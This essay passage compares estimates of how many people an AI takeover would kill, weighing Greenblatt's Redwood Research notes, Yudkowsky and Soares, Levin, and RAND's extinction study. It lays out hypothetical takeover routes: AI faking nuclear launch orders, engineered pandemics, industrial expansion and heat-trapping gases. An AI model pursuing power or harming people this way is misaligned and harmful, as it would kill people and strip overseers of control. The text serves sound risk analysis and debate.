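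A list can avoid most of these problems by printing the question next to the answer. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book co-written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, does this for several people. It shows, for instance, that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave her 20% in answer to a question about her own chance of dying from AI before 2100. The page also criticizes single p(doom) figures because they don't show whether someone thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or merely expects that it won't. Christiano's estimates with and without any effort partly capture this difference. The page quotes his 20% and 46% with their definitions but omits his 22% for takeover, so readers can't work out that he expected most people to survive in about half of takeovers.

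## Whether takeover would kill everyone: Ryan Greenblatt's estimate and its critics

Paul Christiano's estimates imply that about half of AI takeovers would kill most people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, are far more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site).

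They mean literal extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely wipe out humanity by using up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some goal. They don't claim to be certain. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might find a cure in time, but nobody would count on it.

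Ryan Greenblatt finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he guessed that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He called the notes "pretty low-effort", but they break the question into parts, so readers can see which assumptions matter most.

### An AI that doesn't care either way

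Soares had set out the core of the case for extinction in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). It concerns an AI that is indifferent to people. Whatever such an AI wants, it can probably get more of it with more energy and matter, both of which are found in plants, animals and people.

Space contains vastly more resources than the Earth, but Soares replies that an indifferent AI can take both, as long as the Earth yields more energy than the AI uses to collect it. Even an AI that never touched the Earth could kill everyone by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, because the planet would freeze.

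Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. He thinks it would be easier to kill them than to watch them forever. One commenter disputed the second point, arguing that assigning several superintelligent guards to every person would use little energy compared with keeping the people alive, and far less than a trillionth of the available resources.

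In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would not survive by being useful, because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. In his post, Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are alive because some people like having them around.

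Greenblatt accepts much of this. He thinks everyone would die if AI systems had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive. Soares acknowledged that his post didn't show that everyone would probably die, because that conclusion also requires AI systems not to care about people at all. They mainly disagree about how likely it is that AI systems would have some reason to spare people.

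### What counts as death, and three ways to die

Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if it kills everyone within 300 years. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something very different. He later explained that he expected most of the deaths from a takeover to happen within a few years, though the last people might survive much longer.

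The definition also covers uploads, which are computer emulations of people's brains. Someone whose body is gone but whose upload is running counts as alive only if they agreed to the change or would be content with it after thinking it over. Many people would probably define death differently and regard some futures that Greenblatt counts as survival as mass death.

He describes three routes to death:

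- **Killing during the takeover.** AI systems might kill people to win power or to hold on to it. Failed attempts could kill many people too.
- **Industrial expansion.** Once in power, AI systems might build industry on such a scale that it boils the oceans or takes the biosphere apart. People would die as a side effect.
- **An active wish to harm people.** Training material is full of humans, so an AI might end up with strong preferences about them, including preferences that amount to killing them.

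Greenblatt considers the third route unlikely because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than doing particular things to the people now alive. But he notes that an AI might harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them, and he expects the results to be worse than death.

### Why it would cost so little to spare people

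Industrial expansion accounts for the largest part of Greenblatt's extinction estimate, and it is also the cause of extinction that a slight motive to keep people alive could most easily prevent. The main disadvantage for the AI systems would be delay. Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, so AI systems that start expanding later can reach fewer of them.

Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. AI systems could expand at full speed until they had enough industry to build shelters, move everyone in, pause where necessary to keep the environment survivable, and then carry on. He estimates that this would use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. Preserving the Earth as a habitable planet would use more than building shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only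 as uploads might use around a trillionth.

Christiano made a similar calculation in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that AI systems could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People already spend much more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain.

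An AI might have such a preference because of its training. It might also expect someone else to reward it for sparing people. For example, if it later met aliens who cared about humans, it could offer them the survivors' safety in a trade, or at least show that it had behaved well.

Greenblatt also considers "acausal" trade, in which the parties never communicate but act on predictions of one another. In an example from Christiano's comment, a civilisation that kept control of its AI could simulate AI systems that believe they have just defeated their creators, and give resources to those that behave kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt attributed roughly 60% of his hope to some kind of trade and 40% to AI systems being slightly kind.

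A slight motive to protect people might still not be enough. An AI that valued the near future much more than the distant future would see even a month's delay as a large loss. Several AI systems might be racing for resources, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never get round to protecting people, just as large organisations rarely attend to their smallest priorities.

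Christiano thought this kind of race between AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a delay of a few days would matter almost nothing to the systems as a group but could make one of them lose a war. Soares disagreed because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any such conflict short.

### How the numbers add up

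Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that one of these obstacles defeats it. By these estimates, the motive exists and works in 68% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.80), which he rounds to 70%.

He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, one on which AI systems would spend more than a thousandth of their resources. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. The possibility that some AI systems might not want to expand quickly adds a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

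Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI takeover kills everyone at 15% but does not derive the figure. It matches the 15% chance that AI systems have no motive to spare anyone, the case where he expects everyone to die. In another 10% of takeovers, presumably, some people survive because the AI systems have a motive to spare them, but most die.

| Route | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
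|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active wish to harm people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| Killing during the takeover, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Adding the rows slightly overstates the total, since some futures could include more than one cause that would be enough for extinction. If the routes were independent, the total would be 22.5%, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

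In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt expects an average of 35% of people to die. These takeovers contribute about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 35) to expected fatalities. Extinction contributes another 25, so the total is 51%, or "around 50%". About half of the expected deaths therefore occur in takeovers that some people survive.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he arrived at 35%, but his other figures give nearly the same result. With extinction left out, they imply that industrial expansion kills about 16% of people on average, killing during the takeover about 21%, and hostile AI systems perhaps 3%. If these routes are independent and each death is counted once, they combine to about 36%.

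Greenblatt's estimates have changed a good deal. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply about a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover. He later edited the comment to lower the 50% to about 20%.

The discussion after Greenblatt published the 2025 notes made him somewhat more pessimistic. He raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of "something which is effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If the second figure refers only to industrial expansion, as its context suggests, it replaces the 15% in the table and raises the total chance of extinction to about a third.

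### Would AI systems care even slightly?

The estimate depends more on the 85% than on any other input. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes found the reasoning sensible but could not put the chance of even slight concern above 10–15%. The commenter attributed about 1% to preferences from training, 1% to acausal trade with humans elsewhere who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to trade with aliens.

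Changing Greenblatt's 85% to 15% and keeping everything else the same raises the chance of extinction from about 25% to about 85%. Two people can therefore agree on how AI systems would kill people and how few resources it would take to spare them, but still reach almost opposite conclusions about the chance of extinction.

The commenter doubted that training would produce the right kind of concern for people by accident. Developers would have to get a great deal right for an AI to care about actual people and to keep caring once it became superintelligent. If they managed that, the AI probably wouldn't take over. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI's concern for people, if it had any, had gone badly wrong. The commenter expected such an AI to fill its world with crude simulated humans who praise its work.

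Greenblatt replied to similar objections that slight respect for the wishes of existing beings might emerge without any special effort. Humans have some of it, and he doubts they would kill peaceful aliens to take their planet. Another critic objected that humans are a single example, and added that if Greenblatt were right, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would only have to amplify the existing concern. That doesn't quite follow, since a trace of concern could be easy to produce and very hard to enlarge. But the objection about relying on a single example is serious, because nobody has seen what a superintelligence does with a preference it acquired in training.

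Another critic questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would give them a slight share of its resources. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still prefer to keep the galaxy. The critic compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples.

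Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it had, however much that was. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. The critic thought that ignoring the absolute size of a sacrifice looked like a human quirk, and found it implausible that a superintelligence would share it. Greenblatt's 85% therefore depends on AI systems judging a sacrifice as a share of what they have, as well as having some liking for people, and he offers little evidence about how likely they are to judge sacrifices that way.

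### What Yudkowsky and Soares reply

A year before Greenblatt's notes, Yudkowsky had attacked the argument that an AI might spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he pointed out that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, which is the share an AI would give up by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault can easily afford to give someone $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who would like it, because he would also have to want to.

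This refutes people who think humanity is safe merely because the solar system is large, but not Greenblatt, who agrees that an AI would need a motive to spare humanity even if doing so took few resources. Yudkowsky also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't trade for human goods or labour if it could get more from using the sunlight that people need to live. That doesn't address Greenblatt's position either, because he hopes that somebody else would trade with the AI on humanity's behalf.

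In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems will pick up preferences from everything they come across in training. Even if an AI did come to value "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort this one. People who love nature might still want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change humans too.

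Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an undistorted preference could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish that fits within an energy budget, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these examples as illustrations rather than forecasts, and conclude that the right kind of caring is a narrow target.

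The examples make a stronger case for a bad future than for extinction. People stuck with the values of the 2020s would still be alive, however unhappy they became. Very few possible outcomes may include a flourishing humanity, but more include some living humans, because people could survive in cramped, strange or miserable conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small reserve of happy people is unlikely, but this doesn't rule out a reserve of less happy people, which would count as survival in Greenblatt's estimate unless the AI had changed them beyond recognition.

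Soares has conceded part of this. In a reply to Christiano under Soares's own post, he wrote that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to create an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not call survival. He also found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo.

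In a later reply to Greenblatt on Twitter, Soares doubted that the chance of such sales was above 50%. He also expected most versions to involve a step that most people would call death, and considered these cases too exotic to mention when explaining the basic danger. Greenblatt would count some of the same futures as survival, so they disagree partly about what counts as death. They agree that people would at best end up as something like zoo animals.

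Another commenter thought stored copies were also the main weakness of the argument from trade. An AI that wanted to keep its options open could scan everyone and switch the copies off. It could later sell them both to buyers who cared about people and to those who were merely curious, or rebuild the solar system if a buyer wanted that. Greenblatt agreed that copies nobody ever runs are dead, but thought running them would take so few resources that any motive to do so would be enough.

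He also argued that physical survival would not take many more resources than uploading, since in both cases the AI would have to stop and gather everyone up. In the same exchange, he put the chance that AI systems would intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75%, but only if AI systems care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Much of his optimism therefore depends on the behaviour of hypothetical aliens and distant civilisations, for which there is no direct evidence.

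### Killing during the takeover

An AI's slight concern for people would do little to protect them while AI systems were still fighting for power. An AI only a little more capable than humanity faces threats from missile strikes, sabotage and rival AI systems. One commenter thought these threats made a takeover the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. Once such an AI had enough robots to run the economy, it could release an engineered virus to remove most of the uncertainty from its plans.

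Greenblatt bases his lower estimate partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. Several critics replied that coup leaders need people to govern and may face sanctions if they murder too many of them, whereas an AI would need neither subjects nor trading partners. Greenblatt accepted that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a human usurper, but still thought keeping a coup bloodless is often the best strategy.

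Greenblatt used the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed story about how AI might develop, to explain why. The AI systems in it gain power gradually. Killing people early would provoke a stronger response, and by the end the AI systems are so dominant that killing people hardly affects their chances of success. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

Another commenter suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, for example by faking launch orders, and then rebuild with whatever robots and factories remained. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The commenter then conceded that their view of nuclear winter was outdated, and that an AI with advanced technology could prevent much of the famine if it chose to. Nuclear war could therefore greatly raise expected fatalities without making extinction much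 more likely.

Greenblatt's 5% estimate for extinction during a takeover is still hard to assess. The probability should depend heavily on how capable the AI systems are when they act, because weak systems might need to kill people to take over, while very strong ones could ignore them. It should also rise with the number of rogue AI systems, since only one of them has to benefit from starting a pandemic.

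### Few deaths or nearly all

John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction of humanity survives in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

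Levin doubts that people would let industry destroy their environment. He expects that they would fight if the oceans were about to boil, and that either they would beat the AI before it became too strong or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. For example, a pandemic becomes far deadlier once hospitals are full and drug factories have closed, and civilians become far more vulnerable once their army has lost.

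Levin's third argument is an analogy with airliner crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill around half the passengers. He thinks only a narrow range of AI capabilities and intentions would kill around half of humanity. He concedes that the comparison is loose. Passengers all suffer the same impact, whereas people are spread across the planet and would face different dangers at different times.

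He also objects to assuming that a rogue superintelligence would carefully weigh human lives against galaxies. When current AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious persona. A future system might likewise kill everyone, even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. This challenges Greenblatt's low estimates of the chance that an AI would actively want to harm people, which are based on the assumption that its goals would become less peculiar as it reflected on them.

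Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, far above Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show how he derives this from the figures in the table, but two assumptions reproduce it. The first is that a takeover occurs in exactly those futures in which more than 1% of people die, which have a combined probability of 37%. The second is that half of humanity dies on average in the middle group. Expected deaths in the first two groups are then 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points, and 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

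That assumption excludes AI takeovers in which almost no one dies. If such takeovers happened in another 10% of futures, the figure would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore come from how often they expect a takeover that most people survive.

The two-peaked shape explains less of the gap than it seems to. Greenblatt's 35% for takeovers without extinction is an average, so it could combine futures where hardly anyone dies with futures where most people do. He writes that the takeover itself could kill most people or almost no one. Even on Levin's figures, between 1% and 99% of people die in more than a fifth of such takeovers (the middle group's 8 of the 37 points in the calculation above).

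### From a takeover estimate to an extinction estimate

Anyone with an estimate for takeover can multiply it by figures like these. Buck Shlegeris, with his 35% for a takeover within ten years, mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. The calculation is:

- Extinction: 0.35 × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%
- Expected fatalities: 0.35 × 50% = 17.5%, or about 1.4 billion of the eight billion people now alive
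- Takeover with survivors: 0.35 × 75% = 26%

These results are calculated from two people's rough guesses, and Shlegeris only mostly agrees with one of the guesses. He did not publish the results. They leave out deaths that AI causes without a takeover, such as those in an AI-assisted war.

The time spans also differ. The 35% covers takeovers in the next ten years, while Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after a takeover. The 9% is therefore the chance that a takeover happens within ten years and eventually leads to extinction. The chance that everyone is dead within ten years would be lower, perhaps much lower if survivors held out for a long time or the takeover came near the end of the decade.

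With Levin's 89%, the same takeover estimate gives expected fatalities of about 31%. Someone who agreed with Shlegeris about the chance of takeover, but with Yudkowsky and Soares about its consequences, would put the chance of extinction at nearly 35%, about four times the figure implied by Greenblatt's notes.

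## Does the word extinction overstate, understate or obscure the risk?

Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures could call the word "extinction" both too strong and too narrow. It is too strong because he expects three-quarters of AI takeovers to leave survivors, and too narrow because it leaves out what those survivors would lose.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

One argument that "extinction" overstates the risk is that humans are numerous and widespread, which would make it hard to kill everyone.

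RAND, an American research organisation, tested this argument in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team, which included an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". A single convincing scenario would refute it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived.

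RAND's report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads, and even an AI that could launch them all could not target everyone directly or contaminate all the world's usable farmland. If the AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

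The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which an AI would have to find and kill after the people who maintained its power supply and data centres had died. The team left open whether this is a likely route to extinction but wrote that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

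The greatest challenge to the hypothesis came from geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Extra carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. RAND's report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although its authors were unsure what AI would contribute.

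They also considered combinations. A less lethal disease could still lead to extinction if nuclear strikes hit the places where people had survived. A small population might also outlast the attack and then die in the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's team thought none of this could happen by accident. An AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without them. Vermeer considers it possible that someone will build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, and writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. The study therefore supports the claim that extinction would be hard to bring about, but not that it won't happen.

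The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had given no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to these three routes. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

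One reader objected that even a rogue AI would have limited tools, and that RAND's critics should name a method the study had missed. Soares and Greenblatt describe one such method, industrial expansion, which could kill everyone as a side effect. RAND's finding that extinction would have to be deliberate applies only to the three routes the study examined. A takeover could also remove most of the obstacles on Vermeer's list. AI systems that ran the world with robots would already control the physical systems, would not depend on human maintainers and would have little reason to hide.

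RAND's evidence is therefore strongest for an AI that has to act while people still run the world. After a takeover, human survival would depend much more on whether AI systems had any motive to spare people, and the Rotterdam example doesn't show whether they would.

People who warn of extinction but expect most of humanity to survive a takeover are overstating the risk as they see it, but Yudkowsky and Soares are not, because they expect everyone to die.

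### Losses that people survive

The opposite complaint is that "extinction" understates the danger by leaving out lasting losses of freedom and of influence over the future.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose their influence without a coup or any AI system that sets out to gain power. Its co-authors include David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 extinction statement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they stop meeting people's basic needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

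The economy depends on people, who do most of the producing and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received around 60% of national output for more than a century. AI could end that dependence. If AI systems make better and faster decisions, a company that insists on human oversight may lose out to rivals that don't. As AI replaces workers, people lose the wages that give them a say in what the economy produces.

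Governments, too, depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI instead to states funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated security forces would need its citizens even less and might be able to stop protests before they began.

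Ideas have so far depended on people to spread them, which has limited how destructive they can be. An ideology that ruined its believers would usually disappear along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after it had harmed most of its human followers.

Attempts to fix one of these problems might make another worse. If the state supported everyone who had lost their income, it would gain power over people just as it stopped needing their taxes. If it controlled AI-generated culture to protect people, it would also gain control over what they could read and say. Making each AI system follow its user's instructions would not be enough, because society as a whole could still move further from what people want.

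Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than today, but most economic activity serves AI systems' purposes and voting changes very little. Under absolute disempowerment, people might be unable to afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them, or might live under a totalitarian state that has no use for them. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential.

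It also warns that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because people with no resources or influence might be unable to keep themselves alive. An extinction estimate would include only the disempowerment futures that ended in extinction. An estimate for AI takeover might miss many of the rest if its definition excluded power that people had given up voluntarily.

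The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would let this happen. Jedlička objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse, and that it shows society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". People who feared for their jobs or rights would organise, others would organise against them, and countries would adopt AI at different speeds. Any of this could slow or reverse the process.

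Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expect people and institutions that resist AI to lose ground to those that adopt it, and companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail without showing that it would. Jedlička is right that they say much less about how a political struggle over AI would unfold.

If their scenario has a reasonable chance of happening, it can still show that "extinction" is too narrow. Opposition would not guarantee a good result either. Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruption might come before advanced AI arrives, from social conflict over its expected arrival. If that conflict did lasting damage, an extinction estimate would not include that damage either.

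Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less worried about extinction than about some humans using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill" others. A small group with automated police and soldiers would no longer have to worry about its forces refusing orders. An estimate for AI takeover would leave out this kind of oppression as well, because humans would be in charge.

One argument for naming only extinction is that a longer list of outcomes might dilute the warning, just as Hendrycks feared a list of proposals would. Readers know what extinction is, but permanent disempowerment would need explaining, and some readers might not object to a comfortable form of it. Naming only extinction also doesn't deny the other risks, just as a warning that smoking causes lung cancer doesn't deny that it causes heart disease.

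This defence works well for a slogan but is less convincing for a probability, because readers may take a number for extinction as a measure of the total danger. A speaker could also cover much of what "extinction" leaves out in a few words, such as "extinction or a permanent loss of human control".

### Unclear causes, dates and death tolls

Extra words can make a warning vaguer, though. In a September blog post titled *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) criticised the title phrase, which comes from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and asked which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad. The question matters because different outcomes require different evidence and protection.

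Benthall uses a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance of a harmful event, exposure is the value of what people could lose, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. If everyone died, the exposure would include every human life from then until the Sun burned out. But the word "extinction" gives no information about the hazard or vulnerability.

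If the fear is that AI will help someone make an extremely deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus. People then need to know whether anyone could make it and how well societies could contain it, and AI researchers are not the best people to answer those questions. Benthall adds that someone might eventually design the same virus without AI, which would be a reason to spend more on epidemiology and public health.

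If the fear is domination by AI, people's control over their own lives is at risk. Benthall mentions Geoffrey Hinton's remark on the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be "the apex intelligence" should ask a chicken. To assess that danger, researchers might study how human groups have dominated one another, or whether people could cut off the energy and components that AI systems need.

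Benthall finds it strange that warnings about viruses and nuclear weapons cause alarm about AI rather than about the viruses and weapons themselves. This reaction makes more sense if one AI system could attempt several of these attacks or invent a new one, because protecting against a single weapon would not remove the danger. But Benthall is right that a warning that mentions only AI and extinction gives people little idea of what to protect.

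The word also leaves the timing unclear. A pandemic might kill everyone within months. Gradual disempowerment could take generations to lead to extinction, if it ever did, and people alive today might all die of old age first. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. A listener may picture a fast extinction even if the speaker has a slow one in mind.

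Under the strict definition, a forecast of extinction can also turn out to be false even if almost everyone dies. RAND's hypothetical pathogen with a death rate of 99.99% would kill 7,999,200,000 people out of eight billion, and critics who had said that AI would not cause extinction would still have been right.

Warnings of extinction are therefore easy to rebut without addressing the rest of the danger. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) uses the RAND study against that September's warnings to argue that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind. It quotes a newer remark by Vermeer, who calls predictions of extinction "better understood as prophecies" because they rest on critical assumptions that nobody can test. The column also claims that RAND's team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which is hard to reconcile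 with the team's conclusion about greenhouse gases.

The columnist wanted readers to worry about the people who build and use AI, and mentioned an American attack on a school in Iran that the military had identified as a target with AI's help. But even a perfect argument that AI won't cause human extinction would not show whether AI systems could seize power or kill a billion people.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND has a similar problem. The group treats loss of control as the most important existential threat from AI, whereas Vermeer's team deliberately studied only whether AI could kill everyone. A commenter accused the group of moving the goalposts. The group and RAND could both be right, since taking control might be easy even if killing everyone is hard.

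Despite these problems, "extinction" is more definite than most of the alternatives, and much more definite than "doom" or "catastrophe". People who expect a superintelligence to kill people by a method nobody has thought of can't name the method, but they can say in a sentence or two whether they expect any survivors and roughly when they expect the deaths.

### Whether the distinction should change what people do

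Greenblatt thinks takeover and extinction mostly call for the same response, which would make these complaints matter much less. In the Redwood Research notes, he writes that people probably shouldn't act very differently if they come to believe that a takeover would kill 25% of people on average instead of 90%. He thinks the same about a change from 10% to 90% in the chance of extinction given takeover. Either way, humans would lose power and the long-run future would probably be much less good. Christiano likewise thought the exact chance of everyone dying made little difference to his own priorities.

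Their view makes sense for people who care mainly about the long-run future. Suppose someone values that future 1,000 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, and thinks any takeover would destroy all of its value. If present lives have a total value of 1, a takeover that killed 25% of people would be a loss of 1,000.25, and one that killed 90% would be a loss of 1,000.9, which is less than 0.1% greater. For someone who values only the lives of people now alive, the losses are 0.25 and 0.9, so the second is 3.6 times as large.

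In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone to show how much depends on such values. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if people survived, almost all of human history might still lie ahead.

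With today's population, the war that kills 99% would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 1% would add 80 million. Someone who counts only deaths among people now alive should agree with the majority, because the first number is 99 times the second. Parfit reached the opposite conclusion because he also counted the future the survivors might have had.

A permanent AI takeover changes the comparison because people could survive it and still lose that future for good. Each disaster in the table strikes a population of eight billion.

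| Outcome | Deaths | Humanity's long-run future |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | None | Still open |
| Nuclear war that kills 99% | 7.92 billion | Still open if the survivors can rebuild |
| Nuclear war that kills everyone | 8 billion | Lost |
| Permanent AI takeover that kills 1% | 80 million | Mostly lost |
| Permanent AI takeover that kills everyone | 8 billion | Lost |

Parfit argued that extinction would be far worse than a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. By the same reasoning, the main loss in an AI takeover would be the takeover itself, and the number of survivors would matter much less. Someone who counts only present lives would instead consider a takeover that killed 1% of people far better than the nuclear war.

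For people who care about the long-run future, the distinction is unimportant only if they also believe that the takeover would be permanent and that a future under AI rule would have little value. Someone who thinks that most of the value lies in humanity flourishing at all, and that the number of planets it occupies matters much less, would have good reason to care whether AI systems left people one comfortable planet or none.

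Greenblatt limited his claim to "typical worldviews", but his view may be more typical of people who work on AI risk than of the public. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but they did not regard it as uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. More of them judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species. Perhaps people think about individual deaths when the victims are human, but about the species as a whole when they are animals.

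The public cares about more than present lives. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that participants' strongest reasons for calling extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations, as well as the pain of those who died. Yet American participants ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social priorities, behind healthcare and education. Someone with these mixed values could reasonably care about both whether a takeover happens and how many people it kills.

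The distinction also matters to funders. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would kill half of humanity on average, and two hypothetical projects cost the same. The first project cuts the chance of takeover to 19%. The second leaves that chance unchanged but cuts the average share of people killed in a takeover from 50% to 45%.

- First project: 0.01 × 0.50 × 8 billion = 40 million fewer expected deaths
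- Second project: 0.20 × 0.05 × 8 billion = 80 million fewer expected deaths

The second project is the better choice for people who mainly want to save lives, but it does nothing to prevent a takeover, so people who care mostly about the long-run future should choose the first.

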